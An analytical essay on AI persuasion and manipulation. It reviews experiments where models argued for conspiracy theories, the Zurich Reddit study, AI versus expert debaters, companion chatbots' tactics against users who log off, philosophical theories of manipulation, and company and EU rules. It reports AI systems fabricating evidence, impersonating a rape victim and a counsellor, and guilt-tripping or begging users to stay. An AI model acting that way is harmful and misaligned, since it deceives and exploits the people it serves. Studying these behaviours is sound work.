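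A model like GPT-5.2 gives truth an advantage by refusing more often to argue for falsehoods. Suppose it always complies when asked to argue against a false theory, complies 21% of the time when asked to argue for one, and is equally persuasive in both cases. It will then persuade people of the truth nearly five times as often as of a falsehood, even if they can't tell truth from falsehood themselves. But a listener benefits only if she knows which model she is talking to, and a swindler can choose a different one.

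### Corrections, posts and ratings

After conversations in which GPT-4o had promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have lied to them, and had a fresh copy of the model rebut its false claims. In the second study, one participant initially gave a rating of 49 out of 100 to the theory that the government controls behaviour by spreading "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly sprayed from aircraft. The rating rose to 99 after GPT-4o endorsed the theory and made up evidence for it, then fell to 10 after the correction.

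On average, the correction in the first study lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The fourth study also offered a correction to people whom the AI had argued out of a theory, and they kept their new doubts. Corrections therefore favoured the truth, even though the original conversations hadn't. But outside a laboratory, people rarely learn within minutes that someone has deceived them, and even more rarely get a rebuttal of each claim.

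The fourth study also asked people to write a social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and say how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. When the AI argued for the theory, the proportion who would post in support rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but each of these increases could be due to chance. People whom an AI had persuaded of a theory were apparently reluctant to post in support of it, perhaps because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Nobody actually posted anything, but if people behave this way in real life, a false belief will spread less readily than its refutation, even when an AI can persuade people of either one equally well.

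How people rated the AI is less clear. In the first two studies, they rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories higher than the one that debunked them. They gave its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking model's, and found it more informative and less adversarial. Their trust in AI also rose more, although the difference was small and could have been due to chance in the second study. If it holds, this is an unpleasant finding, because it suggests that a company could mislead its users and get better ratings from them as a result.

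But in an analysis pooling all four studies, limited to conversations in which the model argued as instructed, people rated the *debunking* AI 0.23 standard deviations higher and trusted it slightly more. This limit can't have changed the results of the first two studies much, because the model almost always followed its instructions in them. So unless one of the analyses contains a mistake, the later studies must have favoured the debunking AI strongly enough to outweigh the earlier ones. Costello and colleagues do not reconcile the two results, and their abstract mentions only the first. Until somebody reconciles them, it would be unwise to conclude that people prefer an AI that deceives them.

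### More facts than anyone can check

Language models seem to persuade mainly by giving people many facts, or claims that look like facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue for political opinions in conversations with 76,977 British adults. They randomly gave each model one of eight approaches, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, deep canvassing, or presenting facts and evidence. Presenting facts and evidence worked best. Models told to focus on information shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

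Deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive, which is surprising given Kalla and Broockman's success with it. But their canvassers were people on a doorstep who could share their own experiences, and a chatbot has none to share. Kalla and Broockman also measured hostility towards a group of people over several months, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions about policy, mostly straight after the conversation.

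The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims. Across the different approaches, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to focus on information, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. At those rates, a listener who heard 25 claims would hear roughly 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate ones, while a listener who heard ten would hear roughly 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate ones.

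But the falsehoods may not be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Inaccurate claims were also not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model that has to make more factual claims probably runs out of accurate ones. Similarly, Gemini told far more lies than Claude in the conspiracy experiments but raised belief less.

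Requiring accuracy made GPT-4o considerably less persuasive when it promoted conspiracy theories, which we wouldn't expect if falsehoods were only a by-product. The subject may explain this. There are usually plenty of true things to say on both sides of a question about taxes or housing, but fewer that support the claim that the moon landings were faked, so someone arguing for it will run out of points sooner if she can't make them up. An accuracy requirement should therefore help truth most when the disputed conclusion is itself a matter of fact.

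Aristotle noticed that people are most strongly convinced when they suppose that something has been demonstrated. In these experiments, the main danger is closer to this than to the appeals to passion that have most worried critics of rhetoric since Locke. A listener who gets 25 facts in nine minutes has the impression of a well-supported case. She could look up each fact, but in practice she takes them all on trust.

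### How true statements lead to a false conclusion

GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points when it had to be accurate. Ordinary GPT-4o, which was allowed to lie, raised belief by 11.5 points in the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues explain this as paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. A person who arrives late and says there was an accident on the motorway is paltering if the accident was real but didn't delay him. Jones and Bergen give this example to show that a system restricted to true statements could still mislead people.

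A case made entirely of true statements can be much more misleading than that. Suppose a factory burns down and somebody claims that the owners planned it. There are 1,000 known facts about the fire, the owners and the building, and some look suspicious. For example, a camera was broken that week, and the night watchman had called in sick. Suppose also that 5% of the facts would look suspicious by coincidence if the fire was an accident, and 8% would look suspicious if the owners planned it.

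A suspicious fact picked at random is then weak evidence of a plot, with a likelihood ratio of 8/5, or 1.6. Twenty facts picked at random that all looked suspicious would be overwhelming evidence. If they were independent of each other, the ratio would be

1.6²⁰ ≈ 12,000

But a language model told to argue for the plot can search everything it has read about the fire and list the twenty most suspicious facts, rather than twenty picked at random. There are 50 suspicious facts to choose from if the fire was an accident and 80 if it wasn't, so the model can find twenty either way. Its list therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence for or against a plot. A listener who treats the facts as a fair sample will still end up almost certain that there was a plot, even though every fact on the list is true.

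She misjudges how the speaker chose the facts, as people do with a neighbour's story about a miracle drug. Language models make this mistake more harmful. A human conspiracy theorist might need years to collect twenty strange details about a fire, but a model can produce them in seconds for any event that people have written enough about. Fact-checking the claims one by one doesn't help much, because all twenty will pass.

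A better test would ask about the overall impression. Evans and colleagues, whose work Jones and Bergen discuss, suggest that a skilled evaluator could cross-examine an AI system about it, for example by asking whether the user would change her mind after a day of independent research. In the factory fire case, an honest system would answer yes. Jones and Bergen find the idea promising but think it needs more testing. An opponent could also test the impression by listing some of the 950 facts that look ordinary.

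### AI against expert persuaders

How much this matters depends on how persuasive language models are compared with human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with several groups of people in 18,978 typed conversations. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international championship, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed people's views on British political questions, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

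| Persuader | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Championship debaters | 8.3 points |
| Championship debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They learned to make more factual claims, but they improved so little that the gain could have been chance. None of the 275 individual persuaders clearly outdid the AI.

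The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Liu and colleagues suggested that Claude's advantage came partly from sounding certain, with words like "absolutely" and "completely". Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI in their experiments used fewer such words than people did, so certainty can't explain its lead there.

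The questions were about policy, so the experiments can't show whether true conclusions won more often than false ones, but they do show how people responded to accurate and inaccurate claims. The total number of claims predicted how persuasive a group was better than the number of accurate claims did. People's impression that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also linked as closely as accurate ones to people feeling that they had learnt a lot. At least in conversations like these, a listener's sense that a particular claim is true is almost no evidence that it is.

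A final experiment measured what people did. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity, but they usually don't work by typing to strangers and might have done better face to face.

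### From paid conversations to public opinion

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again. Among those who responded, five to ten months after the original conversations, the AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. The AI's remaining effect on opinions was small, but it is notable that any of it lasted so long after one conversation.

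The researchers give other reasons why laboratory results may not carry over to elections or public opinion. Their participants were paid, and a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few people will spend that long discussing housing policy with an AI system that contacts them uninvited. Messages also differ far more in reach than in persuasiveness, so reach can matter more. If one voter in 200 has a conversation that shifts her opinion by 13 points, average opinion moves by 0.065 points. An advertisement that shifts viewers by only 0.2 points moves the average by 0.1 points if half of all voters see it.

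Persuaders on opposite sides may also cancel each other out, as Jones and Bergen noted. The experiments on political opinions and conspiracy theories gave each listener one AI arguing one side, so they didn't measure how persuasive the AI would be against an opponent.

The effects could also be larger. People may talk to chatbots hundreds of times, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Hundreds of millions of people also consult chatbots every week on their own initiative. Someone who asks a chatbot a question is already paying attention, and may trust the answer more than they would trust a stranger's message. In most of these conversations, though, nobody has told the model to persuade them of anything.

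Whether people end up with truer beliefs also depends on what the AI replaces. In the 2026 experiments, some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Much ordinary political campaigning is selective or misleading too. A voter who swaps a misleading leaflet for a chatbot that gets four facts in five right may be better informed, even if she can't tell which fact is wrong, but she may be less well informed if she would otherwise have read a careful newspaper article.

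## When does persuasion without proof become manipulation?

A voter who learns that a chatbot changed her mind may complain that her new opinion is false. She may also complain that the chatbot wronged her by how it changed her mind, whether or not the opinion is true. People who make the second complaint usually say they were manipulated. Manipulation is influence that people consider wrong because of how it works on a person's reasoning, feelings or choices, and philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong. Robert Noggle surveys their answers in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026). Most writers distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but a great deal of influence is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, and not all of it seems wrong.

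Four cases help compare the answers. A surgeon tells a patient "I would have the operation", and he agrees because he trusts her. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet frightens a smoker who already knew the risks. A company selling a food supplement describes the two trials in which people who took it did better and leaves out the eighteen in which they didn't. A woman tells her companion chatbot, an AI system made for friendship or romance, that she is logging off, and it replies that it exists only for her and begs her not to leave.

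### Getting round reason, or tricking it

If manipulation means bypassing a person's reason, the term excludes guilt trips, peer pressure and most of what people ordinarily call manipulation. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as people imagine, but it probably doesn't. None of the four cases fits this definition, because the patient, the smoker, the customer and the chatbot's user all notice what they are told and can think about it before they act.

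A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. The lung photograph would then be manipulative, because it gives the smoker no new information. So would dressing up for a job interview, since a good suit is weak evidence of how the candidate will work. The supplement company would not be manipulative, because it has offered its customers only facts. Most people would say nearly the reverse about the photograph and the company. We could avoid calling the photograph manipulative by allowing that emotions can be rational when they fit their object, as a walker's fear of an adder does. But then we need to know which emotional appeals are acceptable, which is close to the question we started with.

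Noggle himself thinks manipulation is a kind of trickery. In a 1996 paper, he argued that beliefs, attention and emotions each have standards. A belief falls short if it is false, attention falls short if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of these standards. The lung photograph is therefore acceptable if the smoker's fear is in proportion to the danger. The supplement company manipulates its customers because it leads them to a false belief by paltering. The chatbot manipulates its user if it makes her feel guilty when she has no reason to.

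Noggle judged these standards from the influencer's side, so manipulation depends on whether the influencer herself thinks the belief or feeling is faulty. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, treats this as the most significant account of its type. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard. Suppose a woman who believes that a safe vaccine is deadly sets out to frighten her sister about it. By her own standard the sister's terror is appropriate, so she isn't manipulating her, though by an objective standard she may be. Anne Barnhill thinks that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

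Some tactics that people call manipulation involve no trick. In an example from a 1986 book by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with her. He is right that she would be upset. If the surgeon's patient agreed to his operation for the same reason, the surgeon's advice would have worked through pressure rather than trust.

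In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to unify pressure and trickery by treating both as ways of getting someone to make a mistake. He thinks pressure works when people act against their better judgement. A user makes this kind of mistake if she believes she should go to sleep but stays online because the chatbot's plea is hard to refuse. The account fits the patient less well, because he may have sensibly decided to take a pill for the sake of the doctor's goodwill.

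### Influence that people can't see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person makes decisions. One way is to lie, as when someone gets his partner to clean the house by pretending that her mother is coming to visit. Flattery, temptation and the framing of a choice can also work, if the target doesn't notice the influence. The paper stresses concealment because people can allow for an influence they can see, but feel played when they discover a hidden one.

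On this view, the surgeon and the cigarette packet don't manipulate anyone, because they influence people openly. The supplement company does, because the customer doesn't know about the other eighteen trials. The chatbot's plea is harder for this view to explain because it is so obvious. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use guilt openly are usually trying to use it covertly and failing, which would make it only attempted manipulation.

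Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, uses two cases from other philosophers to argue that manipulation need not be hidden. In Barnhill's case, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father considers too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that she will make her parents sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In Moti Gorin's case, Adams wants the same promotion as Wilson, a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of Wilson, offers her alcohol and praises drunkenness. During a bad week she starts drinking again, and she loses the promotion. Adams never tried to hide what he was doing or why, and his plan succeeded, so it is hard to see his behavior as a failed attempt at covert manipulation.

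Defenders of the hidden-influence view could still argue that the chatbot's user can see the plea but not where it came from. If the company had tried a hundred replies and kept the one that held users longest, she would probably want to know that before deciding whether to stay. The influence would then be hidden in the way that matters to Susser and colleagues.

Klenk's own proposal is that a manipulator wants to change what someone thinks, feels or does, and doesn't care whether his method shows her any reason to change. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he calls it indifference, because "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care. He gives the example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They aren't trying to deceive anyone, but giving readers a reason to believe the story isn't why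 they share it.

If Klenk is right, nobody can classify the four cases from the words alone. A surgeon who says "I would have the operation" because of what she saw on the scan is giving advice, but one who says it to every patient to keep her operating list full is manipulating them, even those who need surgery. Similarly, officials may have picked the lung photograph because it shows what smoking does, or they may have tested fifty pictures and picked whichever cut sales most. Klenk's view seems to condemn the second group even if both would have chosen the same accurate picture, which is rather harsh.

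### Can a nudge give a reason?

A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing options or offering rewards. A cafeteria manager might put the fruit at eye level, or a surgeon might say that 90% of patients survive an operation rather than that 10% die. Susser and colleagues think that nutrition labels are acceptable because they help people reflect, but that the cafeteria's arrangement is plausibly manipulative. They add that the good it does could still justify it.

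Critics of nudges say that they bypass reasoning, and defenders often answer that this is unavoidable, since every menu has to have some order. This defence is weak, because passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another either, but that doesn't entitle one of them to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door. The philosopher Neil Levy offers a better defence in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019). He argues that nudging doesn't bypass reasoning at all, because well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind.

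Suppose, for example, that an employer enrols new staff in a particular pension fund unless they choose another. A new employee who hasn't studied any funds may reasonably keep the default, taking it as a sign that someone competent thought it would suit most people. The surgeon's remark gives the patient a reason in the same way. It contains no argument about the operation, but the surgeon knows much more about the operation than the patient does.

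Levy's defence covers the lung photograph fairly well, since fear is supposed to respond to danger and smoking is dangerous. It doesn't cover the chatbot's plea, because sympathy is supposed to respond to distress. The plea triggers the user's sympathy, but there is no distress unless the chatbot really suffers when people log off. Similarly, the supplement company gives a customer a summary of the evidence that looks fair but isn't. Her habits of reasoning would serve her well if the summary were fair.

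Levy's *Nudges in a post truth world* also describes "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to genuine evidence. Such a nudge would improve discrimination between true and false claims if, for example, readers came to believe fewer false headlines but just as many true ones.

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, accepts that nudged people can reason well, but worries that designers can use this to guide them towards the designers' own ends. The pension default is a good sign only if the employer chose it for the staff's benefit. If he chose the fund because it paid him a commission, the new employee's reasoning is as sensible as before, but the employer has exploited it.

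The table sets out what each account implies about the four cases.

| What makes influence manipulative | Surgeon's advice | Lung photograph | Selected trials | Chatbot's plea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It bypasses reason completely | No | No | No | No |
| It is non-rational in any way | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| It tricks someone into a faulty belief or feeling | No, if she believes it | No, if the fear is proportionate | Yes | Yes, if the guilt is misplaced |
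| It is hidden | No | No | Yes | Only if its purpose is hidden |
| The influencer doesn't care whether it gives a reason | Depends why she says it | Depends why officials chose it | Yes | Yes, if chosen just to keep users online |

The surgeon's sincere advice passes every test, even though it rests entirely on trust. The last two cases are worse on most of the accounts, but for different reasons, so a single definition has trouble covering both. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen concludes that there is no single definition and that manipulation is a matter of degree. In his view, an influence is more manipulative the more it exploits psychological weaknesses, relies on concealment, has effects the person doesn't want, and generally treats her like a mechanism to operate.

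### Why truth-tracking matters here

Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The corresponding failure for beliefs is a likelihood ratio of 1, which means the influence works equally well for true and false claims. Whoever directs such an influence decides what share of the resulting beliefs will be true.

Suppose a persuader makes nine true claims for every false one. If the audience is equally likely to accept true and false claims (a ratio of 1), 90% of the beliefs they adopt will be true. If someone else takes over and makes nine false claims for every true one, the share drops to 10%, and nothing in the audience's experience of being persuaded will warn them. If they are five times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one (a ratio of 5), the shares are about 98% and 36%. They would still be worse off under the second persuader, but they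 would reject many of his false claims. German listeners in 1933 were close to a ratio of 1, since radio, which had hurt the Nazis, began to help them once they controlled the broadcasts.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a covert experiment in which researchers in Zurich used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write posts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. They ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds. It is usually sensible to give extra weight to a trauma counsellor's opinion, but when a system can invent a counsellor for any side of any question, the claimed profession no longer makes the opinion more likely to be true.

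Persuaders can also use invented statistics. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study by Timm and colleagues in which AI debaters made up plausible statistics and tailored their arguments to the listener. The AI debaters changed people's minds significantly more often than ordinary human arguments did. Because the study compared them with humans, it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the made-up statistics.

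People can manipulate others into true beliefs, which is one objection to judging manipulation by truth. Suppose a woman forges a letter from a hospital to convince her brother that a vaccine works, and it does. The letter would have convinced him equally well if the vaccine were useless, so the forgery still has a ratio of 1. The example is therefore an objection to judging manipulation by whether the final belief is false, but not to judging it by the ratio.

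The case is harder if she forges letters only to support claims she has carefully checked. Nearly all the beliefs her brother gets from her will then be true, but he would probably still feel wronged if he found out. He would be right on the philosopher Massimo Renzo's account. Renzo holds that getting someone to do what he has good reason to do is still manipulation if it gets him to do it for the wrong reason. Many philosophers would say the forgery is wrong to some extent even if the good it does outweighs the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia article gives the example of a man who uses a manipulative tactic to keep a friend from going back to an abusive partner. He may be right to do it, but it would have been better to find another way.

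The case of Janice's father raises a further problem, because what he told her was true. Her parents would have worried, and after growing up with them she would probably have known if he was making it up, so her belief about them tracks the truth quite well. But the guilt would have kept her at home whether New York was dangerous or safe, so it was no guide to whether she should go.

The opposite objection is that a sincere speaker can mislead without manipulating. Suppose the surgeon recommends the operation because of a badly run trial that would have favoured it even if it did nothing. Her advice then has a ratio of about 1, so it gives her patients almost no evidence about whether the operation works. But she believes what she says, hides nothing, and offers it as a reason, so most of these accounts don't count her as a manipulator. Those who judge trickery by an objective standard would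 have to add that a manipulator intends to mislead people, or at least doesn't care whether she does.

A speaker can therefore have a low ratio without manipulating anyone, or manipulate people despite a high one. For a listener deciding whether to believe something, the ratio matters more than whether the speaker has wronged her. The honest surgeon who relied on the bad trial can harm the listener as much as a swindler can. But if the speaker is manipulating her, the listener has reason to expect the harm to continue, whereas the surgeon would change her advice if she learned about the mistake.

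### When a companion chatbot hears "goodbye"

Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) that people can be fully autonomous while someone manipulates them, so experiments are needed to determine whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. The best-studied case in AI so far is the companion chatbot that discourages users from leaving.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three datasets, users did so in 11% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. The researchers then tested six popular apps. They ran 200 conversations with each app, having GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges before they sent a farewell and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers classified the replies by hand.

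In the five apps that sold companionship or entertainment, 37.4% of the replies used at least one tactic that the researchers considered manipulative, such as making users feel guilty or promising something interesting if they stayed. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. None of the replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used such tactics.

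These figures need some care because the users were simulated and, for three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random. In one reply, the character grabbed the user by the arm and told her she wasn't going. That would be alarming from a wellness coach but may be what somebody wants from a character in a romantic melodrama. Playing on people's emotions is usually acceptable in a play because the audience has chosen to watch it. Only one app contrasted with the others, which is too few to show that a company's purpose explains the difference. The pattern does fit the incentives, since most of the companies earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases and so gain when people stay longer.

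The researchers next tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of the replies, attributed to a fictional app, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

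| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Further messages sent | Would stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Wants to say one more thing first | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user and begs her to stay | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

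Every tactic kept people longer than a neutral goodbye did. (The neutral goodbye was slightly colder in the second study.) Promising one more thing worked best by far. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. The begging chatbot kept people only 26 seconds longer than the neutral one, and made many want to stop using the app.

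The promise of one more thing made people curious, and the other tactics made some of them angry enough to answer back. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Among those who wrote again after the begging reply, 54% were being polite. One participant, after saying they were leaving, reassured a chatbot that said it feared being left alone. Across all the tactics, about three-quarters of the people who wrote again repeated that they were going, which means much of the extra engagement was people trying to leave.

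The begging chatbot may have tried to trick people into misplaced guilt, but this suggests that guilt wasn't what kept them in the conversation. The experiment also can't show how much the manipulation itself contributed, because the neutral reply closed the conversation while the others invited an answer. People also wait to hear more when a friend says "before I forget, one more thing," though the friend isn't manipulating them. A fairer comparison would have included a chatbot that asked an ordinary question.

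The most effective tactic was also the one people minded least. They rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to leave the app or complain about the company. Susser and colleagues would predict roughly this, since people can resist a plea they recognise as one. User complaints therefore give companies and regulators a poor guide to which tactics are changing behaviour.

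A system that tries many variations and keeps whichever holds people longest can arrive at manipulative replies without anyone at these companies writing them. Some philosophers would say that the system can't manipulate anyone, because it has no intentions. Others don't require intent, or say that such a system manipulates only in a looser sense. On Klenk's view, the system manipulates users if it selects its replies without regard to whether they give users a reason to stay. Another possibility is to hold the designers responsible for not taking enough care. The user who stays up too late has the same complaint on all of these views, but they disagree about who is responsible.

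### Company rules and European law

Companies and legislators need definitions before philosophers agree on them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) proposes working definitions for AI-generated text. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for herself. Neither definition requires intent, so they apply to a system that discovers a manipulative reply by trial and error.

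El-Sayed and colleagues admit that their distinction is hard to apply in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence that exercise improves health and shame a client about his body in the same conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes a different distinction, defining persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as avoiding that process through deception. This definition works better for the supplement company than for an open plea. Linch groups persuasion, manipulation and deception together, which makes more sense for assessing AI systems' capabilities than for writing rules about their behavior.

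In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its most advanced models. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. This is mainly a test of outcomes, whereas according to the 2024 paper, too little work had addressed harm in the process of persuasion. A chatbot that pleaded with all its users could meet the paper's definition of manipulation without coming near the threshold.

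Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on how their models may influence people. The constitution that Anthropic issued for its Claude models in January 2026 permits appeals to emotion or self-interest only if they are accurate and relevant, and forbids exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also counts it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. That check would catch the supplement company's method but not a plea, which is made openly, so a plea has to be judged by the rule about emotions. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, says that a model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own through psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts or selective emphasis. Of these rules, this one comes closest to describing the supplement company's method, although the agenda in that case would be the seller's.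 Such rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, and only tests can show how far the models comply.

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. These conditions were already in the 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote. The ban can apply even if the distortion was an effect of the system and not its objective, though the word "purposefully" leaves some room for argument about whether it covers systems that learned the technique unaided.

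The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, also from February 2025, allow a system to appeal to emotion as well as reason if it is open about what it is doing, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people free to decide. An AI version of the lung photograph should meet these conditions. A system that sold the supplement by hiding eighteen trials would not, but the ban would apply only if the harm was significant, for example if customers took the supplement instead of their heart medicine.

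Most companion chatbots would probably escape the ban for the same reason. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, even the most effective reply kept people chatting for less than an extra minute and a half. A lonely user who hears such replies every night might lose far more than that, in sleep or in time with other people. The experiment didn't measure this, because it followed each person through only one goodbye.

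## How much weight should a reason short of proof get?

A listener seldom knows whether a speaker is manipulating her, but she still has to decide how firmly to believe him. Locke thought she should believe a claim only as firmly as the evidence supports it, but Newman thought many reasons can together entitle her to be certain, even if none of them is a proof.

### Locke's tests

In Book 4 of his *Essay*, Locke says a claim can be probable because it fits the hearer's own knowledge and experience, or because others testify to it. He lists six things to consider in testimony: the number of witnesses, their honesty, their skill, the author's purpose (if the testimony comes from a book), the consistency of the account, and any testimony against it. Locke treats error as a fault of judgement, in which we assent to something that isn't true.

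Most of these tests fit into the rule for revising odds. A witness's honesty, skill and purpose affect how often she would make the same report if it were false. The number of witnesses matters because the likelihood ratios of independent witnesses multiply. Witnesses are independent in this sense if, whether we assume the claim is true or assume it is false, one witness's report doesn't change the probability of another's.

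Suppose a driver thinks it equally likely that a bridge is open or closed. Three people tell her it is closed, and each is twice as likely to say so if it is closed as if it is open. If they are independent, the odds become

1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

or 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%. But if two of them are repeating whatever the third told them, the three reports count as one, and the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. If a fourth independent witness of the same quality says the bridge is open, the odds in the first case drop from 8 to 1 to 4 to 1.

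### Newman's case for certitude

Locke thought that a real lover of truth never holds a claim with more assurance than its proofs warrant, and that any "surplusage of assurance" must come from a motive other than love of truth. Newman replies by quoting Locke, who also says that some probabilities come so close to certainty that people rightly assent to them as firmly as if someone had demonstrated them. Under Locke's strict rule, even the small step from near certainty to full assent would be surplus.

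Newman thinks assent has no degrees. A person's reasons may be stronger or weaker, but she either accepts a claim or doesn't. He points out that people keep beliefs long after they have forgotten the reasons, and sometimes lose a belief while the old reasons seem as good as ever. They also fully accept many things nobody has proved to them, such as that Great Britain is an island.

One of Newman's examples supports Locke's view better than his own. A mathematician who has checked a long and difficult proof may still withhold assent until others have confirmed it. Newman says that their agreement can't add to the mathematician's perception of the proof, so inferring a conclusion must differ from assenting to it. But their agreement is evidence that he hasn't made a mistake, so it is reasonable for his confidence to rise.

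Newman also allows that a person can assent fully to the claim that something is *probable*, which removes much of his disagreement with Locke. Locke would say that the driver half believes the bridge is closed, and Newman would say that she fully believes it may well be closed, but on both views she should probably take another road.

Newman argues that reasons short of proof can justify dropping the "probably" when they converge. The Newman Review gives the example of belief in God, where an argument such as the one from design may not win assent by itself but can contribute to a case that does. Arithmetic supports the general idea. A clue with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises a probability of 50% only to 60%, but ten independent clues of that strength raise it to about 98%.

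There is no formula for when to stop collecting clues, so Newman leaves the decision to what he calls the illative sense, the mind's well-developed power of judging and concluding. He compares it to practical wisdom in Aristotle's ethics, which lets a good person see what to do in a particular case. Like practical wisdom, it grows with experience and is specific to a subject, so someone may have it in history but not in philosophy.

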